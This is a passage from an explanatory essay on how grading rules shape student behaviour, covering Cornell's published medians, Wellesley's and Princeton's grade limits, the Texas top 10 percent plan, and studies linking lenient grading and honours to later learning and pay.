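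Very few courses can make a difference near the top. A student with five A-minuses and 27 A's has a GPA of 3.95. If the student had replaced three of the A-minus courses with ones that give an A for the same work, the GPA would be 3.98, Yale's recent cutoff for summa, even though the student would have done no better work and learned no more.

### Half a reform

Cornell intended the medians to inform both the students choosing courses and the people judging those students afterwards. While only the website was running, students could use it to find easy A's, but employers could not tell an easy A from a hard one. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *De-Grading on a Curve* (2011), a student columnist called the website a "how-to booklet" for getting a 4.0.

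If transcripts had also shown the medians, an A in a course where half the class got an A would have impressed readers less, and a B-minus in a course with a C-plus median would have impressed them more. Students would then have had less to gain from lenient courses, so publishing the medians without adding them to transcripts may well have been worse than doing both. Bar and Zussman thought that adding them might weaken the drift towards lenient courses or even reverse it.

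Printing median grades on transcripts might also have worked less well than hoped. In *Putting grades in context* (2012), Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman used another model to show that giving grades this kind of context can still raise the average grade and make some transcripts less informative. The median also helps only if readers take account of it, and a university that picks its top 5 percent by GPA does not.

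Cornell published median grades both online and on new students' transcripts for only three years before the senate took them off the website in 2011, so the complete reform never covered a class for a full four-year degree. In December 2023 the senate voted to take them off transcripts too, starting with that autumn's courses. Senzon reports that the resolution cited the research on grade inflation and students' complaints that the medians were demoralising and inequitable. By then Cornell was one of only four of the 71 universities in the Association of American Universities that printed medians on transcripts.

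Jonah Bernard, an engineering student, objected in The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Student's Plea for Grade Transparency* that the research predated the medians on transcripts, so the senate had ended the experiment without studying their effect. He was right, because the data stop in 2004 and are evidence against the website, which had already been gone for twelve years. Bernard also argued that the website had been fair in one respect, because without it only well-connected students hear which courses are easy. According to Senzon, students kept sharing medians on Reddit, but not everyone would have known to look there.

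The complaint about morale does not depend on the research. Valeria Valencia, the president of Cornell's Student Assembly, told Masci in *Students Question Median Grades* that a student who works hard for an A stops feeling good about it when they see that the median was also an A. That is unpleasant, but the senate in 1996 wanted people to know when an A was the median grade.

Experiments at Stanford give some reason to doubt that students everywhere would react as Cornell's did. In *How a data-driven course planning tool affects college students' GPA* (2018), Chaturapruek, Dee and colleagues randomly chose which students could see past grades on a course-planning platform. Seeing the grades lowered students' GPAs, by 0.16 points according to *Instrumenting and supporting college course-selection decision-making processes*, which describes the same experiments. Chaturapruek and colleagues'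 exploratory analysis suggested that these students behaved differently in their courses rather than choosing different ones. Perhaps some relaxed when they saw how common A's were in a course. Random assignment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of Cornell before and after 1998. However, Stanford students without access to the grades could ask friends who had it, which would hide some of the effect on course choice.

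Occidental College sent instructors reports comparing their grades with their colleagues'. According to *Degrading the Grade*, the strict graders then became more generous, while the generous ones did not change their grading.

### Wellesley limits the grades

Charles Walcott, Cornell's dean of the faculty, told The Cornell Daily Sun in 2007 that he did not expect anyone there to tell professors how to grade. Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, had been telling its professors how to grade for three years. Nearly three-quarters of its class of 2000 had graduated with Latin honours, and the college said it feared its reputation would suffer if employers and graduate schools stopped taking its grades seriously.

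From autumn 2004, the average grade in an introductory or intermediate course at Wellesley with at least ten students could not exceed 3.33, a B-plus. Instructors who thought a class was unusually good could exceed the limit by explaining why in a letter. The Wellesley News reported that the limit covered a little under two-thirds of courses in one later semester.

At Wellesley, economics, mathematics and most of the sciences already graded below the limit, but most of the humanities and the other social sciences had to lower their grades. In *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014) subtracted the change in the departments that already complied from the change in those that had to lower their grades. This removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole college equally, such as a stronger entering class. They used more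 than 100,000 grades from 1998 to 2008 and left out 2003–04, when the faculty were debating the limit and grades had already begun to fall.

| In departments that had to lower their grades | Change relative to departments that already complied |
|---|---|
| Average grade, all students | −0.17 points |
| Average grade, Black students | −0.36 points |
| Average grade, lowest 5 percent on the verbal SAT | −0.30 points |
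| Average grade, lowest 5 percent on a quantitative reasoning test | −0.33 points |
| Average grade, Latina students | −0.08 points |
| Share of grades that were A's | −14 percentage points |
| Enrolment in courses under the limit, per department and semester | −51 students (18.6 percent) |
| Students majoring in the department, per graduating class | −8 students (about 30 percent) |
| Average rating of instructors, out of 4 | −0.11 points |

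The limit lowered grades, as the college intended. The share of A's in the affected departments had been about 29 percent, and it fell by 14 percentage points, or roughly half, as instructors gave B's instead. They did not use very low grades to make room for more A's, which a limit on the average would have allowed. From 2006 their averages crept slightly above 3.33.

The gaps between groups of students are harder to interpret, because their cause can't be determined from grades alone. Grade compression may have hidden differences in performance that the limit then revealed, in which case the college learned which students needed help. But Butcher and colleagues also mention stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. If stricter grading increased that fear, the limit itself may have caused some of the gaps.

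Students also rated their instructors lower. The share who "strongly recommended" them fell by 5 percentage points from about 61 percent, and the share who did not recommend them rose from about 5 to just over 7 percent. This is better evidence that grades affect ratings than the usual observation that generous graders get good ratings, because the college imposed the lower grades. Almost every student filled in the form, too, since doing so gave them timely access to their grades. The drop was much smaller than the one Claybaugh described at Harvard, but at Wellesley whole departments had to lower their grades together, so an instructor's closest colleagues were usually no more generous.

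### Where the students went

Enrolment might have fallen because students were losing interest in the affected subjects anyway. To check this, Butcher and colleagues looked at advanced courses, which had no grading limit. Enrolment in those courses did not fall relative to the other departments, so a general loss of interest is unlikely.

The figure of 51 students overstates how many each affected department lost. A student who switches from sociology to economics lowers enrolment in the affected departments and raises it in the others, so the comparison counts the move twice. If both groups had the same number of departments and total enrolment did not change, a relative fall of 51 would mean that each affected department lost about 25 students and each of the others gained about 25.

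The share of students majoring in economics grew the most, the share in other social sciences fell, and the share in the humanities stayed flat. Stricter grading outside the sciences did not lead many more students to major in science. Owen found a similar pattern at a university where students need introductory economics to get into the business school. Students who chose economics or business because of a higher grade in that course seem to have come from other social sciences.

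Cornell's professors did not react to the website, and a student there could raise a GPA simply by choosing among courses that graded as they always had. At Wellesley, the rule itself made some courses less attractive, and students moved to courses it didn't affect. This difference matters for the design of grading rules. Many of the Wellesley students who moved can't have been looking for the easiest A, because the affected departments still gave higher grades than the others, though by a smaller margin. Butcher and colleagues also found no change in the test scores of the students who chose the affected departments, so the weakest students were not the only ones to leave.

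A department that obeys such a rule therefore loses students. Achen and Courant (2009), in *What are grades made of*, describe grades as part of an economy inside the university that helps determine enrolments and department sizes. Losing students is a particular risk for small programmes, because a college may shrink or close one that attracts too few.

The effect on honours was modest. Wellesley used fixed cutoffs, and summa required a GPA of at least 3.9. Students in the affected departments became no less likely to reach it relative to students in other departments, perhaps because a 3.9 already required nearly straight A's in many different subjects. The share of students in the affected departments who graduated magna fell from about 20 to 16 percent. A committee chooses the members of Phi Beta Kappa, an honour society that takes no more than 12 percent of a class. Its choices did not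 shift between departments. Butcher and colleagues infer that the committee allowed for the stricter grading in some departments.

### Why the limits did not last

Wellesley's students, applicants and recent graduates worried that lower grades would put them at a disadvantage against people from other colleges. Some had found job application websites that would not let them continue with a GPA below 3.5. The economist's answer is that firms which hire on poor information are likely to be poor employers in the long run, but Butcher and colleagues remark that this did little to ease these worries. Some professors also disliked the limit, which they saw as a breach of academic freedom or as interference with the norms of their disciplines, according to Wellesley Magazine's *Anti-grade-inflation policies come of age*.

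The college abolished the limit from autumn 2019, after a year's review. As provost, Shennan (2019) announced the decision in *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy* without giving a reason, so it isn't certain which of these complaints counted most. Departments now have to discuss their grading every year and report on it. The college still sends an explanation of the old policy with its transcripts, which should help graduates from those years if employers read it.

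Princeton University adopted a limit in the same year as Wellesley but applied it to every department, so students had no exempt departments to move to. Each department was to give grades in the A range for no more than 35 percent of course work and 55 percent of independent work, measured over time (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment*). The university never quite reached its target, although A's fell from 47 percent of course grades in 2001–04 (Princeton Alumni Weekly, *A pause in progress toward meeting grade-deflation goal*) to 41.8 percent in 2010–13 (Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Fresh Look at Grading*).

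The faculty dropped the targets in October 2014. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) gives the review committee's reasons. People too often mistook the targets for quotas, and students felt they were competing for "a limited resource of A grades". Clarence Rowley, the engineering professor who led the review, recalled in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* that many thought only 35 percent of the students in each course could get A-range grades. A professor could give more, as long as the department's average stayed down. But students who believed there was a quota had as much reason to worry about their classmates as if there had been one. The share of A's has risen steadily since the targets ended, which suggests that the targets had held grades down even though departments missed them.

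## The Texas top 10 percent plan: choosing weaker classmates

Texas families can improve a child's class rank by choosing another high school, much as students at Cornell and Wellesley could avoid strict grading by choosing other courses for a semester. Since 1998, the state has guaranteed a place at any of its public universities to students who finish in the top tenth of their own high school class. The economists Cullen, Long and Reback found in *Jockeying for position* (2013) that some students responded by choosing schools with weaker classmates.

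### A tenth of every school

Texas adopted the plan after losing affirmative action. In 1996, a federal appeals court ruled in *Hopwood v. Texas* that the University of Texas's law school could not consider applicants' race, and from 1997 the ban covered every public university in the state. Between 1995 and 1997, the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students fell at both of the state's flagship universities, from 20 to 16 percent at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) and from 20 to 13 percent at Texas A&M, according to Cullen and colleagues. Because Texas high schools were highly segregated, supporters expected that admitting the top tenth of every high school class would bring in more Black and Hispanic students without considering race.

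UT Austin had long considered class rank alongside test scores and other evidence. The plan made rank alone sufficient for admission. Each high school calculates rank by its own formula, and students usually qualify on their rank at the end of 11th grade or halfway through 12th.

By 2009, UT Austin was admitting 81 percent of its new students automatically. The legislature then let it stop automatic admissions once they had filled 75 percent of the places for Texas residents, so the university now adjusts the class-rank cutoff to demand. The cutoff fell from the top 9 percent in 2012 to the top 6 percent in 2019, according to the university's letter to the state's education commissioner (UT Austin, 2025). It is the top 5 percent for students entering in fall 2026 and fall 2027, according to UT Austin's *Review & Decision Process*. UT News' *UT Sets Academic Performance Records* (2026) reports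 a record number of freshman applications, so the cutoff may well fall again.

Home-schooled applicants have no class rank, so UT Austin uses a fixed test-score cutoff for them. For fall 2027, the cutoff is 1570 out of 1600 on the SAT or a perfect 36 on the ACT.

### The same student at two schools

Suppose a student does better than 90 percent of students in the state and could attend either of two high schools with 400 students in each class. The student would rank 101st at the selective school and 21st at the neighbourhood school. The top 40 in each class are guaranteed admission to a state university, so the student would qualify only at the neighbourhood school, despite learning exactly as much at either.

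Under UT Austin's current 5 percent rule, the neighbourhood school has only 20 places and the student misses out by one place. The student would now need an even weaker school to qualify, so a stricter cutoff doesn't remove the incentive to look for weaker classmates.

Real schools differ even more than these two. Cullen and colleagues worked out how well a student had to do, compared with the whole state, to reach the top tenth of each high school. On average, a student had to be at the 88th percentile statewide, but the cutoff ranged from the 56th at the least competitive school to the 99th at the most competitive.

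As with other rank cutoffs, a school can't get more of its students into the top 10 percent by raising everyone's grades. But the ranking doesn't correct for how a student came to be in the class.

How much a student gains from the guarantee depends on two probabilities. If *t* is the chance of finishing in the top tenth at a particular school, and *a* is the chance of getting into a flagship through ordinary admissions, then

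gain in the chance of admission = *t* × (1 − *a*).

For a student with an even chance in ordinary admissions, moving from a school where *t* is 10 percent to one where it is 60 percent raises the overall chance of admission from 55 to 80 percent. For a student who already has a 95 percent chance in ordinary admissions, the same move raises it only from 95.5 to 98 percent. The best students therefore have little reason to change schools, and the incentive is strongest for good students whom a flagship might turn down.

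### Motive and opportunity

Cullen and colleagues used the state's test records to follow six cohorts of students from 8th grade, usually the last year of middle school, to 10th grade. The first three cohorts chose their high schools before the plan and the last three after it. The records did not include class ranks, so they used 8th-grade mathematics and reading scores to estimate how each student would rank at each nearby school.

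Cullen and colleagues counted a student as having an opportunity if choosing one high school over another in the same district, within ten miles of the middle school, could change the chance of a top-tenth rank by at least 20 percentage points. Motive was harder to establish because the records did not show which 8th graders hoped to attend a flagship, so the researchers estimated it from surveys and admissions data from before the plan. Among the top tenth of students by test scores, 34 percent applied to a flagship and 5 percent of those applicants failed to get in. In the fourth tenth, 17 percent applied and 48 percent of them failed to get in. Students below that almost never applied, so the study left them out.

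Comparing schools before and after 1998 would have been misleading. Test scores in different districts were converging at the time, possibly because the state had started holding schools accountable for them, and the convergence could look like strong students moving to weak schools. Cullen and colleagues found a similar pattern even when they ignored which high schools students had chosen. They therefore held every school's standard at its level for the first year group, so any later change had to come from students choosing different schools.

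After the plan began, students with an opportunity chose slightly less competitive schools, while those without one hardly changed their choices. To estimate how many students switched, the economists fitted a model of school choice to 226,873 students in 65 districts. They estimated that the plan had led a little over 140 of the 12,675 students with an opportunity in the last year group to a different school. That is 1.1 percent of those students, or 5.2 percent when the estimate is restricted to likely flagship applicants.

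In a 2011 draft, Cullen and colleagues put the share at "as many as 25 percent" of students with both motive and opportunity, but they changed this to at least 5 percent in the published paper. The draft seems to have used a narrower definition of motive. By the paper's estimates, roughly 570 of the 12,675 students would have been rejected by a flagship they applied to, and 140 is about a quarter of 570. But 8th graders can't know whether a university will reject them four years later, so many more than 570 had a reason to want the guarantee. In the published paper, Cullen and colleagues warn against reading the quarter as a true response rate, and the 5 percent is the better guide to how students behaved.

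Even that figure is probably too low, because parents know more about a child's prospects than two test scores show, and the study missed families who had moved before 8th grade. In a survey of Texas students, 10 percent of those who changed high schools between 2002 and 2004 said they did it to improve their class rank.

### Who lost a place

Many of the 140 went on to the neighbourhood high school with their middle-school classmates and passed up a stronger magnet school, which takes students from a wider area. On average, the standard for the top tenth was 19 percentile points lower at the school they chose, and the poverty rate was about 22 percentage points higher.

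Anyone who enters a school's top tenth pushes somebody else out. The less competitive schools had more Black and Hispanic students, so the displaced student was typically Black or Hispanic. About 20 percent of the white students who switched displaced a Black or Hispanic student, while Black and Hispanic students who switched displaced, on average, no white students. Black students switched most often because they had more to gain from the schools near them. Among likely applicants with an opportunity to switch, 9.4 percent of Black students did so, compared with 2.9 percent of white students. Overall, the top tenth still became slightly whiter, contrary to the plan's purpose.

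The 140 students a year made almost no difference across the state. Before the plan, UT Austin admitted about 97 percent of Texas applicants from the top tenth of their classes. Only about one in six 10th graders went on to a public college in Texas. Most of those who might have wanted the guarantee had no school nearby that would improve their chances enough. High schools also typically make transfer students wait before they can count towards the top tenth, which discourages switching in the last two years.

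The incentive has become stronger since then. Students without a guarantee now compete for about a quarter of UT Austin's places for Texas residents. As *a* falls, the gain from the guarantee grows, and students have more reason to choose a school where it is easier to get.

### Houses, courses and the final year

If families want to live near weaker schools, house prices there should rise. In *Ranking Up by Moving Out*, Cortes and Friedson (2014) found that prices did rise, and that the effect was weaker where there were fewer schools to choose from. In a 2010 version, they estimated that homes in districts with the weakest fifth of schools gained 4.9 percent relative to homes in the next fifth. They found no such shift between the top two fifths, where the plan should have made little difference.

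That check is reassuring, but the two groups of districts were not very alike. About 35 percent of the weakest schools were in highly urban areas, compared with 12 percent of the next fifth. The price data also covered only three years before the plan. The 2010 version found that the number of homes grew by 11.6 percent more in the weakest districts, which is a lot to attribute to a plan that changed so few students' choice of high school. Some of it may be urban growth, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

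Students can also improve their rank without changing schools, because each school sets its own ranking formula. Suppose a school counts an A as 5 points in advanced courses and 4 in ordinary ones. A student with straight A's in 20 advanced courses averages 5.0. If the student also joins the orchestra and earns an A there, the average drops to 4.95. Near the top of a large class, that could lower the student's rank by several places, so skipping orchestra is the safest choice. The extra points are meant to stop students from avoiding hard courses, and they do help, but they also penalise perfect work in any course the school doesn't classify as advanced.

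The guarantee may reduce effort once a student has it. In one large urban district, students who barely qualified at the end of 11th grade earned lower grades in their final year, and took fewer advanced courses, than students who had not qualified. Administrators at the flagships indicated that they were unlikely to withdraw an offer over poor final-year grades. The difference between the groups was small, and the estimates become imprecise when the comparison is limited to students closest to the cutoff. These results also cover only effort after students have qualified. Experiments on relative grading are better evidence on whether competing for a rank makes students work harder in the first place.

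### Did class rank find good students?

The best argument for the plan is that test scores reflect the school as well as the student. If a school's scores are low because it has weaker teaching and fewer advanced courses, comparing its students only with each other removes an unfair disadvantage. If they are low because a magnet school has taken the best students in the district, the same comparison penalises the magnet's students for having good classmates. Both explanations are surely true to some extent. One way to judge which matters more is to look at how the students admitted by rank did at university.

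*Minority Student Academic Performance under the Uniform Admission Law* compared top-tenth graduates of "Longhorn" high schools, which mostly served poor urban areas, with lower-ranked graduates of the competitive schools that traditionally supplied UT Austin. The Longhorn students arrived with much lower test scores, but through 2001 they performed as well or better academically at the university. Their ranks evidently measured something that the tests missed. The scholarships, mentoring and academic support that the university gave students from these schools may also explain some of the result.

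*Winners and Losers?* (Black, Denning and Rothstein, 2023), a larger study, followed two groups of students into work. The plan "pulled in" highly ranked students at high schools that had sent few people to UT Austin, and "pushed out" students below the top tenth at schools that had sent many. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Results of Texas's Experiment in Increasing College Diversity*, the pulled-in students became 5.3 percentage points more likely to attend UT Austin and 3.7 points more likely to graduate from a four-year college in Texas. They also earned more nine to eleven years after high school. The pushed-out students went to less selective colleges, but their graduation rates and earnings did not fall.

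This is good evidence that the plan did little harm and some good, but weaker evidence for choosing students by class rank rather than test scores. Texas did not systematically collect class ranks before the plan, so Black and colleagues had to predict them, mainly from test scores. As a result, the students they classed as pulled in had higher test scores than the ones pushed out, and a statewide ranking by test scores would have favoured them too. The study can't show how students with high ranks and low scores did, and the choice of measure matters most for those students.

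*Transparency and Percent Plans* (Kapor, 2024) offers another explanation for the plan's success, which is that students knew before applying that they would get in. Kapor estimated that the plan made top-tenth students 9.1 percentage points more likely to attend a flagship, and that two-thirds of this increase came from that information. Students at poorer schools had previously been unsure whether they would be admitted. The students the plan drew in earned better grades than those they displaced. But in Kapor's simulations, a guarantee that weighed rank and test scores the way ordinary admissions did also improved results. Much of the benefit therefore came from the clear promise, which a university could also make with a fixed cutoff.

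The guarantee can influence only students who know about it. The Hechinger Report describes research in which high schools that received extra outreach were 17 percent more likely to send students to UT Austin. Education Next's *Texas Ten Percent Plan Brings More Students to State’s Flagship Universities* reports that the guarantee made eligible students in one urban district almost 60 percent more likely to enrol at a flagship, but mainly by drawing them away from selective private colleges, so for some students it mattered less than it might seem.

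*Do Bans on Affirmative Action Hurt Minority Students?* found that the six-year graduation rate of minority students in the second tenth of their class fell by 3.3 percentage points after Texas replaced affirmative action with the top 10 percent plan. This compares the plan with affirmative action, not with ranking students by test scores.

### If changing schools were free

Class rank can correct for unequal schools only if most students attend the school they would have attended anyway. A student who turns down a magnet school for a weaker one benefits from the correction despite having had a better option, although four years at the weaker school may well bring some of the disadvantage that the correction is meant to offset. Classmates may benefit from having a stronger student among them, except for the one whose guaranteed place that student takes.

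Cullen and colleagues worked out that if students could change schools freely, strong students would keep moving to schools with easier competition until the top tenth of every school contained only students from the top tenth of the state. The plan would then admit the same people as a single statewide ranking and would no longer correct for unequal schools.

In Texas, distance, house prices and the drawbacks of a weaker school keep this from happening. Choosing weaker classmates is much easier under Harvard's average percentile rank, since a student there only has to take a different course for a semester.

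## Higher grades tested against later learning and pay

Some Texas students chose weaker schools to improve their class rank, and some Cornell students chose courses with higher grades. It is harder to tell whether they learned less as a result. Checking this requires a second measure of quality, preferably a later one that nobody was trying to raise at the time. AI researchers can use a stronger reward model, and education researchers have used results in the next course and pay after graduation.

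### Better scores now, worse scores later

At most universities, judging professors by how their students do in later courses would be misleading. Strong students may choose demanding professors, and would do well later whoever had taught them. Students who learned little calculus may never take another mathematics course, so later grades would not show what they failed to learn.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by studying the US Air Force Academy. Its registrar spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across the classes of each required course and otherwise assigns students to professors at random, so one professor's students are about as able as another's. After introductory calculus, all students, even humanities majors, must take courses that build on it, such as physics and aeronautics.

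Calculus professors at the Academy also cannot raise their own students' grades by marking leniently. They all follow the same syllabus and give the same exams, and each professor marks the same question for every student. During the years of the study, they could not set their own quizzes or assignments. If one professor's students consistently scored higher, the reason was almost certainly the teaching.

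Using the records of 10,534 students, Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor affected scores in calculus and in the later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus scores raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.6 percent of the points in the course. Calculus professors made an equally large difference to later scores, but it didn't seem to be the same professors who did well on both. Carrell and West split the later effect into two parts:

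effect on later scores = *ρ* × effect on calculus scores + other lasting effects,

where *ρ* is the proportion of the gain in calculus that carries over. If higher calculus scores reflected lasting knowledge, *ρ* would be well above zero. The estimate was −0.14.

When Carrell and West ranked the professors on both effects, those near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other (a correlation of −0.68). This correlation overstates how certain the pattern is, because it treats each professor's estimated effect as exact. The model's estimate of how the two effects vary together was not statistically significant, and its margin of error was wide enough to include gains that lasted in full. The study found no sign that the gains lasted, but the evidence that they reversed is weaker.

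Professors' experience gives some support for a reversal. Those who had taught at the Academy for more than three years had an effect on calculus scores 0.79 standard deviations below that of their colleagues, but an effect on later scores 0.66 standard deviations above. Both differences were statistically significant, though they rely on the same estimated effects as the rankings. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so the newer ones may have taught mainly what it tested while the experienced ones taught the subject more broadly.

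Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause, but they mention a more cynical possibility, that students with a disappointing calculus score may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it. If so, the later scores partly reflect that extra effort and are a weaker measure of what the calculus professor taught.

Students preferred the professors who raised their calculus scores. Their ratings of how well a professor helped them learn had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the professor's effect on calculus scores and −0.31 with the effect on later scores. Their answers about how much they had learned followed the same pattern. The professor who ranked last for later scores was sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus scores. A university that promotes professors on such ratings may well be rewarding teaching that does less for later scores.

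At the Academy, a GPA partly corrects for this because it also includes grades from the later courses. Where students can choose their courses, someone whose calculus grade overstates what they learned can stop taking mathematics and keep the grade.

### When the teacher is lenient

Common marking at the Academy removed lenient grading from the comparison. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) studied lenient grading itself, using records of about 870,000 high school students in Los Angeles and 800,000 in Maryland.

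The researchers first predicted each student's grade in mathematics or English from their score on that year's state test, along with earlier grades, test scores, absences and other information. A teacher counted as lenient if their students regularly received higher grades than predicted. The researchers estimated a teacher's leniency in any year from the teacher's other years, so that one unusual class would not distort the results.

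Lenient teachers also tended to be worse at raising test scores, with a correlation of −0.41 in Los Angeles and −0.31 in Maryland. In a simple comparison, some of the effects of weak teaching would therefore have looked like effects of leniency. Denning and colleagues separately estimated how much each teacher improved test scores, as well as later attendance, behaviour and progress through school. They then compared students whose teachers were similar on these measures but differed in leniency.

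The lenient teachers' students did worse later. This makes it unlikely that they got high grades with ordinary test scores because their teachers were good at something the test misses, such as teaching students to work in groups. Students of teachers with such a skill should do better later.

Denning and colleagues measured leniency in giving passing grades separately, by predicting whether each student would pass rather than what grade they would get. The table shows the effect of one year with mathematics and English teachers who were, on average, one standard deviation more lenient.

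| Outcome | Lenient with grades in general | Lenient with passing grades |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's mathematics test, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | No clear effect |
| Next year's English test, Los Angeles | −0.021 standard deviations | No clear effect |
| Repeating a year, Los Angeles | No clear effect | −1.2 percentage points |
| Finishing high school within five years, Los Angeles | −0.8 points | +0.5 points (weak evidence) |
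| Finishing high school within five years, Maryland | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| In college a year after high school, Maryland | −0.6 points | No clear effect |
| Bachelor's degree within six years, Maryland | No clear effect | −0.3 points |
| Pay one year after high school, Maryland | −$56 | +$40 |
| Pay six years after high school, Maryland | −$145 | No clear effect |

General leniency harmed students on most of these measures. The loss on the next mathematics test was about a fifth as large as the gain from having teachers one standard deviation better at raising test scores. In Maryland, where high school students take fewer state tests, the loss in English was smaller and there was no clear loss in mathematics. Students above and below the middle of their class in eighth grade lost similar amounts on later tests.

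Lenient passing marks work differently because a student who fails has to retake the course and may not get a diploma. Raising a B to an A has no such benefit and mainly removes a reason to study. Students with below-average grades in eighth grade benefited most from lenient passing marks. But they also seem to have moved some students from four-year to two-year colleges, and the early gain in pay faded. Leniency in passing students is hard to separate from leniency in higher grades in Los Angeles, where the correlation between them was 0.86. In Maryland it was only 0.36, but just 2 or 3 percent of students there failed a course.

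These results give a university more reason to be strict with A's than to fail more students. However, they come from comparing high school teachers who work in the same system. If every teacher became lenient at once, colleges and employers would probably adjust how they read the grades, which could change the effect on pay.

Denning and colleagues calculated that a teacher one standard deviation more lenient costs each year's students a combined $213,872 in lifetime earnings. They assumed that the loss over the first six years after high school, about 0.9 percent of pay, lasts for life. They put the present value of a student's lifetime earnings at $522,000, which makes the loss about $4,700 per student. They attributed half of that, about $2,300, to each of the student's two teachers, and a typical teacher has 92 students a year. Pay at around age 24 is a rough guide to a whole career,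 so this estimate is much less certain than the effect on the next year's tests.

Early pay can also be a poor measure of learning. In the same Maryland data, students whose teachers were good at raising test scores earned $55 less in the first year after high school, almost exactly the same loss as students of lenient teachers. They may have earned less because they were studying, since slightly more of them were in college. By the sixth year their loss was no longer statistically significant, while the loss for lenient teachers' students had grown. More time in college can't explain the lower pay of lenient teachers' students, because fewer of them went.

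Unlike the Air Force Academy, these schools did not assign students to teachers at random. Denning and colleagues checked whether lenient teachers had different kinds of students, using data left out of their predictions, such as results from two years earlier, and found almost no sign of it. They also cite a study by Insler and colleagues at the US Naval Academy, which does assign students at random. Instructors there who gave higher grades tended to lower their students' results in follow-on courses.

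### What an honours label is worth

Graduates with honours usually earn more than those without, but they may also be more able or harder-working. To find out what the label itself is worth, economists use a regression discontinuity design, which compares graduates just above and just below a cutoff. If honours require a 3.5, a graduate with a 3.49 and one with a 3.51 have probably learned about the same amount, but only the one with the 3.51 can put honours on a CV. Pay should rise smoothly with GPA, so a jump at 3.5 suggests that employers are paying for the label.

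Khoo and Ost (2018), in *The effect of graduating with honors on earnings*, studied Latin honours in the United States using records from Ohio. Honours raised graduates' earnings by about 3 percent for two years, but the benefit disappeared by the third.

Feng and Graetz (2017), in *A question of degree*, studied British degree classes at the London School of Economics. A First there requires at least four marks of 70 or more, usually out of nine courses, so a student's fourth-highest mark can decide the class. Students whose fourth-highest mark just reached 70 were about twice as likely to get a First as those who just missed it. Getting a First rather than an Upper Second raised graduates' chance of working in a high-wage industry by 14 percentage points, and getting an Upper rather than a Lower Second raised it by 10. Feng and Graetz noted in an earlier version (2015) that employers could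 usually have looked at the individual marks, but that these are harder to interpret than a degree class.

Astruc--Le Souder, Bargain and Locks (2026) followed people with master's degrees from the Sorbonne in Paris, which awards honours at averages of 12, 14 and 16 out of 20, in *A Question of Honor?*. Atay, Asik and Tumen (2023) studied honours awarded at a GPA of 3.0 in Türkiye, in *Impact of Graduating with Honors on Entry Wages of Economics Majors*. They found no effect on entry wages for women, and almost all of the effect for men came from graduates of less prestigious universities.

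| Graduates | Distinction | Gain in pay | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Latin honours | About 3 percent | First two years, gone by the third |
| London School of Economics | First instead of Upper Second | 3 percent | Six months after graduation |
| London School of Economics | Upper instead of Lower Second | 7 percent | Six months after graduation |
| Sorbonne, master's degrees | High Honours, at 14 out of 20 | About 8 percent | First year, gone by the second |
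| Türkiye, men from less prestigious universities | Honours, at a GPA of 3.0 | About 4 percent | First job |

The London figures may overstate the gain in pay. In the 2015 version, Feng and Graetz did not observe wages, so they assigned each graduate the typical wage in their industry. The figures therefore mainly reflect who got into well-paid industries. The published version also reports gains in annual salary, which are smaller, at 2 and 4 percent.

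Economists usually explain the fading by saying that employers rely on the label until they have seen how well someone works. Some advantages last longer. Two years after graduation, people just above the Sorbonne's cutoff of 14 were still 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to have a permanent contract. A good first job can evidently keep helping after employers stop relying on the label. Only 13 percent of graduates answered the survey used in this study, though the response rate did not jump at the cutoffs.

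There is much less evidence about the very highest honours. Only 2.2 percent of the Sorbonne graduates averaged more than 16, and Astruc--Le Souder and colleagues suggest that this distinction is too rare for employers to use in screening applicants. They may be right, but with just 71 such graduates in the sample, the study would not have detected even a large effect of the label, positive or negative, on their chance of having a job after four months.

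These findings also make pay a less reliable check on grades. For a year or two after graduation, employers are partly paying for the grades themselves, so inflated grades may raise pay without any extra learning. Denning and colleagues cite research by Landaud and colleagues in which students whose GPAs were higher by chance benefited in the long term. This strengthens the evidence that lenient teachers do harm. Their students earned less even though they left with better grades than their test scores predicted, which should have helped them, if anything.

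A graduate just above a cutoff is hardly better than one just below it, so the extra pay rewards getting over the cutoff by any means, including taking a single easy course. Khoo and Ost looked for signs that students had manipulated their GPAs to get honours and found none. The usual test is whether more students than expected finish just above the cutoff. It can detect students who do just enough to qualify, but a student who chooses lenient courses throughout a degree may finish well above the cutoff and go unnoticed.

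Examiners at the Sorbonne can add "jury points" to a student's average, and they mostly give them to students who have just missed a cutoff. Astruc--Le Souder and colleagues had to use the averages from before these points were added to make a fair comparison.

The cutoffs in London, Paris and Türkiye were fixed, so students knew what they needed and could stop worrying once they were safely above it. A student hoping to finish in the top 5 percent doesn't know exactly what GPA that will take, so they have a reason to keep collecting easy A's until the last semester.

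## Grading on a curve: effort and sabotage

Universities hope that students will work harder when they compete for a limited number of honours, but students could also give up or make things harder for one another. Economists call a contest for a fixed number of prizes, such as promotions, a tournament. They often compare it with a piece rate, which pays a worker for each unit of output, whatever anyone else produces. Grading on a curve is also a tournament, because it gives each grade to a set share of the class.

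### How a prize affects effort

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out the simplest case. Two workers compete for a prize *W*₁, and the loser gets a smaller prize, *W*₂. Each worker's output is the sum of effort and luck. Whoever produces more wins, and the margin makes no difference. Each worker keeps adding effort until

cost of one more unit of effort = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(*d*),

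where *g*(*d*) is how much that unit raises the chance of winning when the two workers' efforts differ by *d*. Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes and on how close the contest is. If luck follows a bell curve, so does *g*, which is highest when the two are level.

Suppose two students compete on an exam, and luck shifts each student's score, with a standard deviation of 10 or 20 points. The table shows how much one more point of effort raises a student's chance of winning.

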